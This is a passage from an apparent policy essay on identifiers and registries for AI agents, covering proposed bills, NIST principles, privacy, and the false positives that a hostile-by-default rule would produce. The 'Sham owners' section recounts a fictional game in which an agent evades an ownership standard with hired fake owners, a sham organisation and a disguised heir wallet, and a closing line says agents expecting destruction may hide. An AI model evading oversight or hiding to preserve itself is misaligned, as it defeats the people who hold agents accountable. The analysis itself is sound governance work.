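AI agents don't yet have a general equivalent of a ship's flag or a drone's Remote ID signal, but governments, standards bodies and researchers are designing several. A policy of treating unaccountable agents as hostile by default would probably depend on one of these schemes, because a defensive system can't investigate who is responsible for an agent during an attack. It can, however, check an agent identifier, a credential that shows which agent is acting and usually who is responsible for it. A registry links these identifiers to responsible people, and its operator can withdraw an identifier.

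### How a website checks an agent

Suppose the accountant had registered her newsletter agent while she was alive. The proposed schemes differ in their details, but a typical check might go like this:

1. The accountant proves her identity to the registry, perhaps with a passport, and accepts responsibility for the agent.
2. The agent generates two linked numbers, a private key that it keeps secret and a public key that anyone may see. The registry issues a credential, a small file with the public key, an entry number, the agent's permissions and an expiry date, and signs the file with its own key.
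3. When the agent requests an article from the publisher's website, it signs the request with its private key and attaches the credential.
4. The website uses the registry's public key to check that the credential is genuine, and the agent's public key to check that the signature on the request matches.
5. The website asks the registry whether anyone has withdrawn the credential.
6. On the expiry date the credential stops working, unless somebody has renewed it.

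Only step 1 connects the agent to a human. Step 4 proves that whoever sent the request had the private key, but that could be the agent, a copy of it or a thief. It doesn't prove that the accountant wanted the article, or that the agent still runs on the model she chose. Step 5 shows that nobody has withdrawn the credential, but there may be a problem that nobody has reported to the registry. If the registry had asked only for an email address in step 1, the later steps could link the agent only to that address, however secure they were.

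*Law at the Speed of AI* similarly argues that the technical protocols agents already use can establish that an agent exists and that somebody gave it access, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether the grant of authority was valid. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, separates knowing which software is making a request from knowing whether to allow it. A website can often confirm an agent's permission without learning who granted it. That may be enough for a shop to complete a sale, but a publisher with a complaint needs to reach a person.

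When the accountant dies, steps 3 to 5 continue to work. The agent still has its key and nobody has told the registry, so the publisher's website would receive a valid credential from an agent that no longer has an accountable principal. How long this lasts depends on the renewal in step 6. If the credential lasts 90 days and the accountant has to renew it in person, it will lapse within 90 days of her death. If the agent can renew it by paying a fee, it may never lapse. Under a strict renewal rule, credentials would also lapse when owners are in hospital or forget to renew, so a lapsed credential doesn't prove that the owner is gone.

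Agents that create other agents are harder to identify. Flanagan writes that participants at a recent meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, discussed the difference between identifying a piece of software and identifying one running copy of it. If a helper agent uses the credential of the agent that created it, a website can't tell which of them acted, but if every helper needs its own, registries will have to issue credentials to programs that may exist for only a few seconds.

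### Who would have to register

Alan Chan and colleagues proposed agent identifiers in *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), along with real-time monitoring and logs of what agents do. Leibo and colleagues cite later work by Chan, and by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, suggesting that an agent might need a registration certificate to take part in the economy. Hadfield and the economist Andrew Koh have also suggested that certain AIs should register as legal persons.

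American lawmakers have taken up registration for a narrower purpose. Senator Mark Warner released a draft of the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* in June and introduced the bill in the Senate on 21 July, when it went to the Commerce Committee. It was still pending there when the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine analysed it. The bill is mainly about competition. It would stop platforms with more than 50 million American customers from shutting out agents those customers have chosen, but an agent's provider would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to get this access. A person who runs her own agent would count as its provider.

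Under the June draft, the FTC may let providers register by attesting that they meet its terms. The FTC or an approved certification body then has 180 days to evaluate the registration. A platform may refuse an agent if its provider hasn't registered, if the agent repeatedly facilitates fraud or malicious activity, or if the customer has withdrawn consent. A platform that refuses an agent on security or privacy grounds has to give reasons and allow time, provisionally 14 days, to fix the problem. The provider can appeal, and the FTC can overrule the platform.

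The bill covers only agents that a user has expressly authorised, so an agent that acts for nobody gains no right of access under it. But an agent whose owner registered it and then died might stay on the register for years. The draft requires the FTC to set up procedures for removing providers that break their duties, but that provision doesn't mention providers who have died. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the bill also doesn't address agents that control a person's browser and use a platform as if they were that person. A platform might mistake such an agent for an ordinary customer and never notice that an identifier was missing.

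A second bill, the Stop Rogue AI Act, covers agents inside an organisation's network. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced it in September. According to the Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026), it would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write standards for finding every agent on a system, verifying who built and operates it, and revoking its access at any time. Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* reports that the standards would be voluntary for most organisations, though the bill would push federal contractors to meet them.

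In February NIST (2026) invited comments on how organisations should identify, authorise and audit agents, and in October it published ten principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026). According to the summary in Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, each agent should have its own identity, separate from the people it works for but traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and it should not be able to alter the record of its actions. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet every principle.

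The think tank CEPS, in *AI agents cannot be governed without their own digital identity* (2026), called on the EU to start building identity infrastructure for agents. Estonia has the most advanced plans in Europe. The Government of Estonia's *Estonia to become first country to create digital identities for AI agents* (2026) announced "AI ID codes" in June, which some newspapers took to mean that bots would get legal rights. By September the plan had become more modest. Anni Lehari, who leads the project, said in ERR News' *AI agents will not get Estonian ID codes* that agents would not receive personal codes and that the announcement had been a communications tactic. She said the important thing is to be able to link an agent to the person it acts for, who remains responsible. The project runs until the end of 2028, and its legal and security questions are still under discussion.

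*Built for Delegation* (Ilves, 2026) is a personal account of the design under discussion in August. A person would get a second official number for all the software that acts on her behalf. The number would come from a visibly different series and be kept in a separate register. Mandates attached to it would record what she allows and until when. Estonians already use such mandates to let an accountant file a company's taxes under the accountant's own identity. On a government website, the number would identify the person an agent was acting for, but not necessarily which of her agents it was, whereas NIST wants organisations to know both.

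ERC-8004, titled *Trustless Agents*, is a registration standard for agents on blockchains. As Hu and Fangting describe it, each agent gets a number in an identity registry, and two other registries record its reputation and the results of checks on it. The number stays with the agent as it moves between services. The standard doesn't require a named human, so an ownerless agent could register and build a good reputation.

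*Law at the Speed of AI* sets out the strictest proposal, the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA). AULA treats an agent as a legal object, much like property, and anchors it to one or more identified people or companies. Because every agent needs this anchor, AULA bars agents that act on their own behalf. Each agent also has legal terms that computers can evaluate when it acts.

| Proposal | Who registers | What the record shows | What happens to the unregistered |
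|---|---|---|---|
| AI AGENT Act (bill) | The agent's provider, who may be its user | The provider, and whether it meets its duties | Large platforms may refuse access |
| Stop Rogue AI Act (bill) | Each organisation lists the agents on its own systems | Who built and operates each agent | The organisation may deny or revoke access |
| NIST's principles (guidance) | Organisations that deploy agents | The agent, who launched it and what it did | Each organisation decides |
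| Estonia's design (under discussion) | The person the agents act for, and perhaps companies | The owner, and what her agents may do | Presumably no access to state services as somebody's agent |
| ERC-8004 (blockchain standard) | Anyone with an agent on the blockchain | The agent's number, reputation and checks | Customers have no record to consult |
| AULA (academic proposal) | The people or companies responsible for the agent | The responsible person and the legal terms | Participating systems refuse it |

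### Refusal and attack

These proposals let platforms and organisations turn away an unregistered agent or withdraw its access to their own systems, much as a bank may refuse a customer without identification. None of them authorises anyone to attack the agent or pursue it into other systems.

A more forceful bill before Congress, from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, targets companies. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order leading AI companies to slow or shut down models the department considers too dangerous, according to Axios. According to Lieu's office, in *House Lawmakers Introduce Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Bill*, it would generally cover systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, at companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them. A company that ignored an emergency shutdown order could face penalties of up to $20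 million a day. Such an order could reach the newsletter agent only through the company whose model it rents, and the agent has already changed models once.

Leibo and colleagues propose a scheme closer to outlawry, and make the comparison themselves. In one version, an agent that breaks the rules loses its registration, and other agents must refuse to deal with it or risk sanctions of their own. This could shut the agent out of all lawful trade, but it doesn't give anyone permission to break into the server where the agent runs. The agent is also penalized for misconduct rather than for lacking an owner. Someone who wants to treat ownerless agents as hostile by default could use any of these schemes to find agents without identifiers, but would need some other authority to use force against them.

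### Why a missing identifier is weak evidence today

A defender who treats a missing identifier as a sign of hostility is assuming that an unregistered agent has no accountable principal, and that an agent without one is dangerous. Both assumptions are poor at present. Most owners have had no official scheme to join. The FTC has no register of agents, Estonia is still discussing the design of its register, and NIST has yet to publish its practical guide.

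Even careful organisations have agents they don't know about. Gottheimer's office points out that employees can activate agents, and suppliers can build them into other software, without the organisation noticing. *Law at the Speed of AI* states that most organisations now have agents in use that nobody approved, often without the directors' knowledge. Such an agent would be missing from any registry, but a solvent organisation is behind it and could quickly shut it down.

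The value of a missing identifier depends on how many harmless agents have one. Let *a* be the share of harmless agents that carry a valid identifier, and *b* the share of hostile agents that do. Finding that an agent has no identifier multiplies the odds that it is hostile by:

(1 − b) / (1 − a)

Suppose one agent in 1,000 is hostile (all figures here are invented). If 5% of harmless agents and 1% of hostile ones have identifiers, a missing identifier multiplies the odds that an agent is hostile by 0.99/0.95, or about 1.04, and the defender learns almost nothing. If 99% of harmless agents and half of hostile ones have identifiers, the multiplier is 50, and an agent without an identifier has a 4.8% chance of being hostile. The earlier formula justified suspension at about that level, but on most assumptions deletion would require a much higher probability.

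Something similar happened with websites. In 2018, when most web traffic was already encrypted, Google Chrome began to label every unencrypted site "Not secure". Ten years earlier, the warning would have appeared on most of the web, and people would have learned to ignore it. The warning meant that others might be able to read or alter the traffic, not that the site's owner was a criminal. Criminals also obtained the certificates that encryption requires, so a phishing site could avoid the warning.

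Identifiers could become common on one service long before they are common across the internet. If a tax office required every agent to sign in with an identifier and gave owners a year's notice, an agent without one would stand out on the office's website but not when reading a public blog. A defender should therefore ask what share of lawful agents carry identifiers on the service it protects, not just across the internet.

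Even if registration were nearly universal, a scheme like AULA would by design deny an identifier to an honest agent without a principal, however well it behaved. A missing identifier would then be quite good evidence that an agent was ownerless, but it would not help a defender tell honest ownerless agents from hostile ones, because neither could register truthfully. The hostile ones might even be more likely to have an identifier, since they would be more willing to lie to get one.

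### Privacy, anonymous speech and sealed names

People have good reasons not to attach their names to everything their agents do. Flanagan gives the example of someone whose agent looks for a flight that accommodates a medical condition, stays within a budget and gets her to a job interview without her employer finding out. The agent's instructions would reveal her health, finances and plans to leave her job, while an ordinary browsing history might show only that she visited some airline websites. Flanagan worries most that identifiers will let different services combine what they know about a person, even if each learns only a little.

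Ilves explains that Estonia's state registries, banks, pharmacies and schools all use the same eleven-digit code for a person, so one system can easily find the right person in another. He contrasts this with most foreign work on digital identity, which aims to reveal as little as possible beyond the fact that someone needs to prove. A single permanent number for all of a person's agents would make it easy to find out who answers for them, but also to connect everything they do. Both effects would depend largely on who could see the number.

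Identification rules can also threaten anonymous speech. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the US Supreme Court struck down a ban on anonymous campaign leaflets. The case concerned a woman who had handed out leaflets against a school tax. Someone in her position today might ask an agent to write and post her arguments, and a rule that made the agent display her name would expose her to the same retaliation as signing the leaflet. But anonymity also protected the operator whose agent published an attack on Scott Shambaugh, the Matplotlib volunteer, and left Shambaugh with nobody to hold responsible.

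A registry could address both cases by keeping the owner's name sealed until a court orders its release. Car number plates are a rough model, since anyone can note the number but most people can't look up the owner. An agent's identifier could likewise be a number that websites can't use to identify the owner. The registry could issue a different number for each website, so that websites couldn't combine their records by matching numbers.

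Group signatures, which David Chaum and Eugène van Heyst introduced in 1991, can keep an agent's owner private but traceable. Any member of a group can sign a message, and the recipient can confirm that some member signed it but not which one. A designated authority can identify the signer. Newer versions can divide that power, for instance between the registry and a court, so that neither can identify an owner alone. Hu and Fangting mention personhood credentials, some of which hide more and prove only that the holder is a real person. These might help a website limit each person to one account, but if no authority can trace a credential to its holder, nobody can be held accountable for what the agent does.

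Sealed names have two weaknesses. A government that persecutes its critics can demand names under its own laws, so dissidents may want a registry in another country or no registry at all. Court orders are also slow, and a publisher under attack can't wait weeks for one. But in the first hour, the publisher needs someone who can stop the agent. The registry could forward an urgent message to the owner without revealing her name, and suspend the credential if she doesn't reply. A defender would learn much more about whether the agent still has an accountable principal from several unanswered messages than from a missing identifier.

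### Sham owners

A registry can also list an owner who doesn't exist or doesn't control the agent. Hu and Fangting explore this with ERC-42424, a fictional Ethereum standard dated 20 February 2035. They developed it as a game in which one team designed rules to keep every agent under human ownership and the other looked for ways to defeat those rules. Language models helped play both sides.

The standard requires every agent on the blockchain to have a designated heir and either a human owner or a community that governs it. When a registry of deaths records that the owner has died, the heir has a limited time to claim the agent. If the heir doesn't, verified humans vote on a new owner, and if too few of them vote, the agent passes into common ownership. Under this rule the accountant would have had to name an heir, so the agent would probably have gone to her daughter instead of running for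 years without anyone's knowledge.

The attacking team begins with the record of deaths. Thieves bribe witnesses to declare a living woman dead, and her agents pass to someone else before she finds out. A system that automatically transfers valuable agents when their owner dies also gives somebody a reason to kill the owner. The designers respond by requiring several independent witnesses with money at stake and a delay during which the supposedly dead owner can object. They also make it harder to pass as human, but each new power that comes with a verified human identity makes a fake one more valuable.

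In the last round, an agent defeats the standard by complying with it. Besides hiring people to pass as its owner, it sets up an empty organisation to serve as its governing community and creates a new wallet, disguised as a verified person's, which it names as its heir. When its real owner dies, ownership passes to that wallet, so the agent owns itself. Hu and Fangting expect designers to respond with stricter checks and agents to find ways around them, with no natural end to the contest.

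The scenario assumes agents that can run a long, elaborate fraud, but the methods involved are already in use. Shell companies have long had directors who know nothing about the business, and the tanker Midag claimed a false flag. Warner's June draft might be open to the same kind of deception. If the FTC let providers register by self-attestation, a sham provider might have up to 180 days before anyone examined its claims. Gottheimer's office seems aware of the danger, since it wants organisations not to rely on a vendor's word alone when verifying an agent's origin.

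Sham owners would also make a missing identifier less informative. In the earlier example, half of the hostile agents had identifiers. If nine in ten had them, the multiplier would fall from 50 to 10, and an agent without an identifier would have only about a 1% chance of being hostile. The defender would then spend most of its effort on careless or privacy-minded people who hadn't registered, while most hostile agents presented valid identifiers.

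Truthful registration might not have helped Hugging Face either. The attackers worked partly through somebody else's account, so even if OpenAI had registered every agent, Hugging Face might have seen a valid credential and blamed an innocent customer. Identifiers work best for agents that benefit from being recognised, such as one buying something in its owner's name. An intruder has good reason to hide its identifier or use someone else's.

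### Whether every agent should need a human sponsor

Leibo and colleagues doubt that a compulsory sponsor would be enough even if nobody cheated, since sponsors can die or deny having foreseen the harm. They distinguish sponsors who are owners, with rights over an agent that usually include selling or destroying it, from guardians, who have a duty to look after it, as a company's directors have a duty to the company. Neither kind of sponsor guarantees that someone who has lost money will have anyone to sue.

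Leibo and colleagues also think some ownerless agents will be useful. People might come to trust a particular AI to settle a certain kind of dispute, and go on using it after its owner had died. It could work well for years and then become harmful because it or the world had changed. If many businesses depended on it by then, switching it off could also do harm. They therefore want the law to be able to hold the agent itself to account, for instance by taking away its money or registration.

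A supporter of compulsory sponsorship can accept most of this and improve the rule. It could require an owner to name a successor when she registers the agent, and to give that person a working way to stop it. The registry could contact the successor as soon as the owner missed a renewal. Leibo and colleagues suggest a fund to pay for damage, modelled on the *peculium*, money that a Roman slave owner set aside for a slave to trade with and that limited the owner's liability. Such a fund would remain after the owner died. Lawmakers could also make sponsors strictly liable, meaning liable even if they took reasonable care and could not have foreseen the harm. *Law at the Speed of AI* treats strict liability as an open question and warns that it could deter people from using agents at all unless they have a practical way to manage and insure the risk.

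Some people would still release agents without a sponsor, and those agents would ignore the sponsor rule, but they could just as easily ignore a rule to register in their own names. Leibo and colleagues recognise that an agent under sanction might copy itself and obtain new credentials, much as the owners of a failed company sometimes start another to escape its debts. Their proposal therefore needs reliable registrars and services that refuse unregistered agents, and so does a sponsor rule. Hu and Fangting observe that their fictional standard binds only the willing, but add that law has the same limitation and society still depends on it. If registration is cheap and useful, most owners will probably comply, and investigators will have fewer untraceable agents to deal with.

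This reply is a good argument for having sponsors, but it doesn't cover every agent. The accountant might have named her daughter as successor, and the daughter might have moved abroad and never seen the registry's letters. The credential would then expire while the agent kept sending the newsletter as usual. A website operator who checked the credential would learn that nobody had renewed it, but would still have to look at what the agent was doing to tell whether it was a threat.

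## Legitimate agents that the default would catch

An agent counts as legitimate here if its conduct isn't hostile, regardless of who, if anyone, owns it. Many agents visit websites without a verifiable identifier, and most of them seem to be doing ordinary tasks. Under a hostile default, a defender who mistook a missing identifier for a missing owner would treat them all as hostile. The default would also catch a smaller number of agents that have no accountable principal but do no harm, like the newsletter agent in its first two years without one.

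### How many flagged agents would be harmless

Stojan (2026) reports in *When an AI agent acts on its own, who answers for it?* that Arkose Labs, which sells tools for detecting and controlling bots, classed 77.4% of AI agent sessions in the third quarter of 2026 as legitimate. Of those, 97.7% carried no verified disclosure of what the agent was or whom it represented.

In 1,000 sessions, 774 would therefore be legitimate, and about 756 of those would be undisclosed. Suppose the other 226 were all harmful and undisclosed. A defender who flagged every undisclosed session would flag about 982, and about 77% of them would be legitimate. If some of the harmful sessions were disclosed, that share would be even higher.

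On these assumptions, flagging undisclosed sessions is also barely better than picking sessions at random, since 23.0% of undisclosed sessions are harmful, compared with 22.6% of all sessions.

These figures come from Arkose, a security vendor that has an interest in them because it sells a product for sorting agents into good and malicious ones (Help Net Security, *Arkose Labs expands Agent Trust Manager to govern agent sessions*, 2026). The figures also count sessions, so a few busy services could account for a large share.

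Most importantly, an undisclosed agent may still have an owner. Arkose Labs' *Personal AI Like Muse Is Already Your Customer* reports that under 3% of legitimate sessions have a "verified signature", so "undisclosed" seems to mean mainly that an agent didn't sign its requests. Arkose Labs' *Arkose Agent Trust Manager Helps Companies Accelerate Revenue* describes "non-disclosing good agents" as assistants and browsers that act for real users. The 77% therefore estimates how often a default based on identifiers would be wrong, not how many ownerless agents are harmless.

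*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 AI agents in use, offers some better evidence that lawful agents rarely identify themselves. It found that 21 of the 30 had no documented practice of disclosing by default that they were AI. Only seven published stable identifiers and network addresses that a website could check, and six made their traffic look like an ordinary Chrome browser's. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests, yet Arkose lists ChatGPT's agent mode as non-disclosing, so Arkose's categories may be less exact than its percentages suggest.

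Another security company, Cequence, examined 281,627 agent visits across five industries in October. According to Help Net Security's *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans* (2026), 85% of the visits only read pages or compared products. Cequence also found agents posing as desktop browsers on a telecom company's sites, where they signed in, reviewed bills and put devices in shopping carts. They became identifiable when nearly all of them switched to a new browser update within 48 hours, while human customers took about two weeks. Cequence scored more than 270,000 of their transactions as automated but not malicious, and the traffic continued under monitoring. A hostile default would probably have cut off customers who had asked an assistant to check their phone bill.

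Figures from Thales, also a security vendor, suggest a lower rate of harm than Arkose's. Help Net Security's *Bad bots make up 40% of internet traffic* (2026) reports that just over 10% of sessions by AI fetchers, which retrieve pages for users, and nearly 9% of sessions by AI crawlers triggered Thales's rules for detecting bad bots. But these figures leave out AI programs that didn't identify themselves and couldn't be detected, which probably include many of the worst.

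The name an agent gives doesn't help much either. Infosecurity Magazine's *Bots Hide Behind AI Agent Names to Hunt for Secrets* reports that 63% of visits made under the names of Perplexity's agents were attempts to find passwords and other secrets. Any bot can use Perplexity's name, and a defender would need signatures to exclude the impostors, but almost all legitimate agents lack signatures too.

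None of these sources gives the number of agents without an accountable principal. Finding out whom the default would hurt, and whether anyone could object in time, requires looking at particular kinds of agent.

### Owners with good reason to hide

GreatFire is a China-based organisation that has monitored and circumvented Chinese censorship since 2011. Its *Our Team* page gives only pseudonyms for its two founders. GreatFire says that its systems, which use AI, monitor more than 600,000 websites and have recovered over 3 million censored posts, and that more than 5 million people have used its browser to reach blocked sites. Some of this software may be too simple to count as an agent. But it runs continuously and looks for holes in other people's networks, and a stranger would have trouble finding its owner.

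GreatFire's systems have owners, since the founders can change them or switch them off. The broadcaster VOA confirmed the identity of one founder, who goes by "Charlie Smith", without publishing his real name. Benjamin Ismail, one of the organisation's directors, uses what seems to be his real name, so a defender with a complaint could reach somebody. The founders are hiding mainly from the Chinese authorities, who want to hold them accountable.

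If a defensive system disabled GreatFire's software, people in China would lose a way to read blocked news, and some of the recovered posts might not exist anywhere else. Most users could not safely complain. GreatFire's staff could object within hours, but they might have to reveal who they are to prove the software is theirs.

Many people have more ordinary reasons for privacy. Flanagan mentions someone who needs an agent's help with websites because of a disability. That user is an accountable principal, but a website can't identify her. She would notice quickly if her agent stopped working, but she might have to disclose her disability to every site that blocked it.

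### Hobby and open-source agents

Volunteers run a lot of useful software. ClueBot NG, for example, uses machine learning to find and undo vandalism on Wikipedia. It broke down four times in the first half of 2011. The researchers Stuart Geiger and Aaron Halfaker found that bad edits took almost twice as long to undo while it was down, though human editors eventually caught up.

Wikipedia requires bots to have an operator and approval, so it knows whom to contact about ClueBot NG. The owner of a similar agent on a small forum may never have told anyone about it. He can still stop it and pay for any damage. If a defender disabled the agent, he would probably notice within days. But he might assume it had crashed and restart it without realizing that he needed to object.

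### Company agents that nobody remembers

Arrakis Security examined thousands of its customers' agents over 12 weeks. Help Net Security's *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* (2026) reports that about 76% of the enabled agents hadn't run in 60 days. Arrakis's chief executive, Tal Baron, said nobody removes unused agents because in most companies nobody owns them. SC Media's *The hidden identity challenge of agentic AI* warns that agents can keep operating long after the employee who created them has left.

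Baron presumably means that no employee is responsible for the agents. The company is still accountable for them, so they aren't ownerless, but when someone calls about them, the company may take a while to realize that they are its own.

Supporters of the default are right to worry about the security of these agents. Anyone outside the company who knew the right web address could start about a quarter of the dormant ones, in some cases gaining the use of any passwords they still held. That is a good reason for the company to shut many of them down, but a vulnerable agent becomes hostile only if someone hijacks it.

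Some of these agents also do work that nobody notices until it stops. Help Net Security's *Who collects the keys when an AI agent retires?* (2026) describes a hypothetical agent that keeps a customer's record current and a separate system that reads the record every Monday to prepare renewals. If somebody deletes the agent, the company sends a quote based on weeks-old information.

The people who could object are those who rely on the agent, but they may not know they rely on it until it is gone. In IT Brew's *How to decommission an AI agent*, Guy Bourgault of the technology company Concentrix recommends auditing the last 60 days of activity, but that could miss an agent that runs once a quarter. In IT Brew's *Boo! Beware the ghost admin!*, Erich Kron of the security company KnowBe4 suggests that companies disable a suspicious account and wait a few months before deleting it, to see what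 breaks.

### Trading bots

Cryptocurrency markets never close, so traders leave bots running while they sleep. Other people can see a bot's wallet address but not its owner's name. Nearly all of these bots have an owner who collects the profits and can turn the bot off. Many follow fixed rules and use no AI, but a defensive system that looked for unsupervised programs with money and no named owner would still catch them.

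Markets can depend on such bots. MakerDAO, a lending system on Ethereum, relied on independent bots to bid for borrowers' collateral when loans went bad. On 12 March 2020, the price of ether crashed and the network became so congested that many of the bots stopped working properly. With hardly any competition, a few bidders took more than $8 million of collateral for almost nothing, at the borrowers' expense.

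The owner of a trading bot has a strong reason to object when it stops earning, and he might do so within minutes if he is awake. But a market can move a long way in those minutes, and restoring the bot afterwards wouldn't reverse the trades.

### Agents in a dead person's estate

The accountant's newsletter agent had no accountable principal for years after her death because nobody knew about it. An executor who knew could have taken charge of it with the rest of her estate and dealt with complaints, which would have shortened that period to a few weeks or months.

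Deleting the agent during that time could have cost the heirs its savings and income, and they couldn't have objected, because they didn't know they had it. Even heirs who know about the agent may have no access to it, like the family in Hu and Fangting's scenario, and a defender in a hurry might not wait for them to prove their claim. Subscribers would notice when the next issue didn't arrive, but they couldn't restart the agent.

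Some people may want an agent to keep acting after they die. *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* describes a website where people draft instructions for such an agent and rehearse them in a simulation. One participant wanted an agent to bless the grandchildren every year at Qingming, the Chinese festival for honouring ancestors. Christian participants were comfortable giving their agents permanent charitable duties. These are early observations from an art and design project that has never activated an agent for anyone who has died.

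An agent built to this design would have no owner once its original owner died, because no relative or court could change its instructions. It could stop only in ways the owner had approved in advance. If a defender destroyed it, a charity might lose a regular donation, and the grandchildren might lose something they valued more. They could complain, but probably only after the agent was destroyed, and they might struggle to show that they had a right to defend it.

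### Services released without an owner

Developers sometimes give up control on purpose so that users don't have to trust them. For example, the core programs of Uniswap, a cryptocurrency exchange on Ethereum, hold tokens that people have deposited and swap them according to a published formula. The company that maintains the best-known website for using these programs cannot rewrite them or take the deposits. They are fixed programs, not AI agents, so they are only a precedent for what somebody might do with an agent.

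Fagan imagines an automated service that files simple tax returns for people on low incomes. Suppose a charity released such an agent, gave it enough money to run for ten years and destroyed the keys. The agent would then have no owner. If a defender disabled it a week before the filing deadline, its users could lose its help. They would have a strong reason to object, but each might have only a small refund at stake.

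Fagan worries that such a service's income might escape tax, which would let it undercut competitors that pay. Tax rules also change, and an agent that nobody corrected could begin filing incorrect returns. That would be a good reason to warn its users or stop the service, but only once there was some sign of it. Neither problem makes the agent hostile from the day of its release.

### A trusted AI that settles disputes

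Leibo and colleagues imagine an AI that settles disputes. Once its owner had died, it would have no accountable principal, however well it worked. Two businesses might still prefer it to a human arbitrator because it is faster and cheaper, or because they can't find a person they both consider impartial.

This example is hypothetical. The closest real case Leibo and colleagues mention is the AI that Albania's government said it had appointed minister for public procurement, and that AI has a government behind it.

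If a defender disabled the dispute-settling agent, cases in progress would stop and contracts that named it would need a new arbitrator. Leibo and colleagues compare an agent that a whole network depends on to a bank that is too big to fail. Businesses that used the agent would probably notice at once and could support their objections with contracts. But they might not all object, since a company about to lose its case could welcome the shutdown.

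The agent's mistakes would also be hard to correct, because nobody would be there to hear an appeal. For a supporter of the default, this is a reason not to let people become dependent on such an agent. It is also a reason to find the agent a new owner while it is still working well, which would preserve the service its users want.

### Damage to hosts and users

Force against an agent can also hurt people who have nothing to do with it, because the agent runs on somebody else's machine. Cloud companies often put several customers on the same physical computer, so if the publisher's defensive AI broke into the newsletter agent's server and damaged it, other customers' websites might fail too.

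Blocking malicious activity can harm innocent users even when a court has approved it. In 2014 Microsoft obtained a court order giving it control of domains belonging to No-IP, a company whose service criminals were using to run malware. Microsoft meant to block only the malicious traffic, but many of No-IP's innocent customers also lost their connections. Microsoft returned the domains within days.

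Agents on household devices would raise a similar problem. In 2017 an anonymous programmer released BrickerBot, which permanently disabled badly secured routers and cameras so that criminals couldn't add them to botnets. The owners lost their devices even though they had done nothing wrong beyond buying insecure ones. If defensive systems permanently disabled television boxes with an AI agent on them, they would also harm the owners, whose electricity the agent was already stealing.

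On a blockchain, there may be no single machine to damage. Hu and Fangting recall that in 2016, stopping one rogue program, The DAO, required a disputed change to the whole Ethereum network. Some participants refused the change and continued with the old version, so the decision about one program split Ethereum in two and affected everyone who used it.

Destroying an agent can also destroy evidence. Akamai's *Fraud and Abuse Report 2025* (2025) calls a compromised system a crime scene and advises companies to preserve logs that a court would accept. The records may matter even if no crime occurred. *Who collects the keys when an AI agent retires?* gives the example of an agent that helped decide who qualified for a loan for 18 months. Two years after the agent is replaced, a rejected applicant's lawyer asks why she was turned down, which depends on the model, data and policy in use on the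 day of the decision. If the company has deleted those records, she may never find out whether the agent treated her fairly.

Hosts are usually easier to find than owners, because a network address normally leads to the company that provides it. So a host could often object in time if the defender contacted it before acting. Someone with an infected television box probably couldn't object, since she is unlikely to know an agent is on it.

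### Giving owners a deadline

Most of these agents have owners, so a supporter of the default can reply that the owners should come forward. A government could give owners fair warning by announcing that every agent needs a registered owner by a certain date, and treat only agents still unregistered after that as hostile.

Google has tried something similar with Android apps. It announced in August 2025 that developers would have to verify their identities, and opened registration to all of them in March 2026. The rule took effect on 30 September in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand, and Google will begin extending it to other countries in January 2027. By Google's count, registered apps already account for more than 99% of Android installs worldwide (Help Net Security, *Android developer verification will reach every install source*, 2026).

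A similar response from agents' owners would make the default far more accurate. If owners registered the agents behind 95% of the legitimate sessions in Arkose's figures, and no harmful agent was registered, a defender would flag about 39 legitimate sessions and 226 harmful ones in every 1,000. The share of flags that were mistakes would fall from 77% to about 15%, or to about a quarter if half of the harmful sessions came from agents with sham registrations. The deadline is therefore a serious answer to the argument from false positives.

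But the remaining mistakes would mostly affect owners who couldn't register safely and agents with nobody to register them. Google's 99% figure counts installs, which popular apps dominate, so many small apps could still be unregistered.

| Group | Does it have an accountable principal? | Would a deadline help? |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymous owners | Yes, but a hidden one | Only if the registry could keep names from those who would misuse them |
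| Hobby agents | Yes | Yes, if registering is cheap and easy |
| Forgotten company agents | Yes, the company | Yes, if the company searches for them |
| Trading bots | Usually | Yes, for owners willing to be identified |
| Agents in an estate | Not until someone takes charge | Only if an heir or executor knows about the agent |
| Agents meant to act after a death | No | Only if the owner arranged a sponsor beforehand |
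| Services released without an owner | No | No, unless someone can take them over |
| The dispute-settling AI | No | No, unless its users find it a new owner |

Android also shows how such a rule can harm people who have reason to fear being identified. Techzine's *Google to require registration for Android developers, starting in September* reports that developers must normally provide their name, address, phone number and a copy of their ID. The digital rights group EFF warned that volunteers and developers who work under pseudonyms might abandon Android. For example, it said, someone who makes a tool that helps dissidents avoid surveillance would have to trust Google not to give his details to a government.

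Google has since let students and hobbyists register without a fee or government ID, but they may share an app with at most 50 devices. This exemption would not help GreatFire, whose browser has millions of users.

Somebody else can't always register on an absent owner's behalf, either. F-Droid, a store for open-source apps, said that it could neither take over the identity of its developers' apps nor force independent developers to register, according to heise's *F-Droid*. Similarly, the company that hosts the newsletter agent could forward the government's notice to the accountant's email address, but it couldn't accept responsibility in her name.

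Google's penalty for unregistered apps is also much milder than a hostile default. Google says malware is 50 times more common in apps from outside sources than in those from its own store, yet people can install an unregistered app if they change some settings, wait 24 hours and restart their phone. Pressure from critics may explain some of this leniency, but Google has not treated unregistered apps as malware.

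A longer notice period would give companies more time to search for forgotten agents, and heirs more time to go through a dead relative's papers. It wouldn't help an agent whose owner has died without heirs or has given up the keys for good. Such an agent could meet the deadline only if the law let someone else take it over. For untraceable agents on cloud servers, Fagan proposes that the first person to gain access and take custody become the owner.

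## How a hostile default changes what agents and owners do

A registration deadline works only if owners respond to it. Some would register their agents or shut them down, but others would hide them better. Capable agents might respond too, since an agent that expects to be destroyed if found has a reason to hide.

### Deterring abandonment and release

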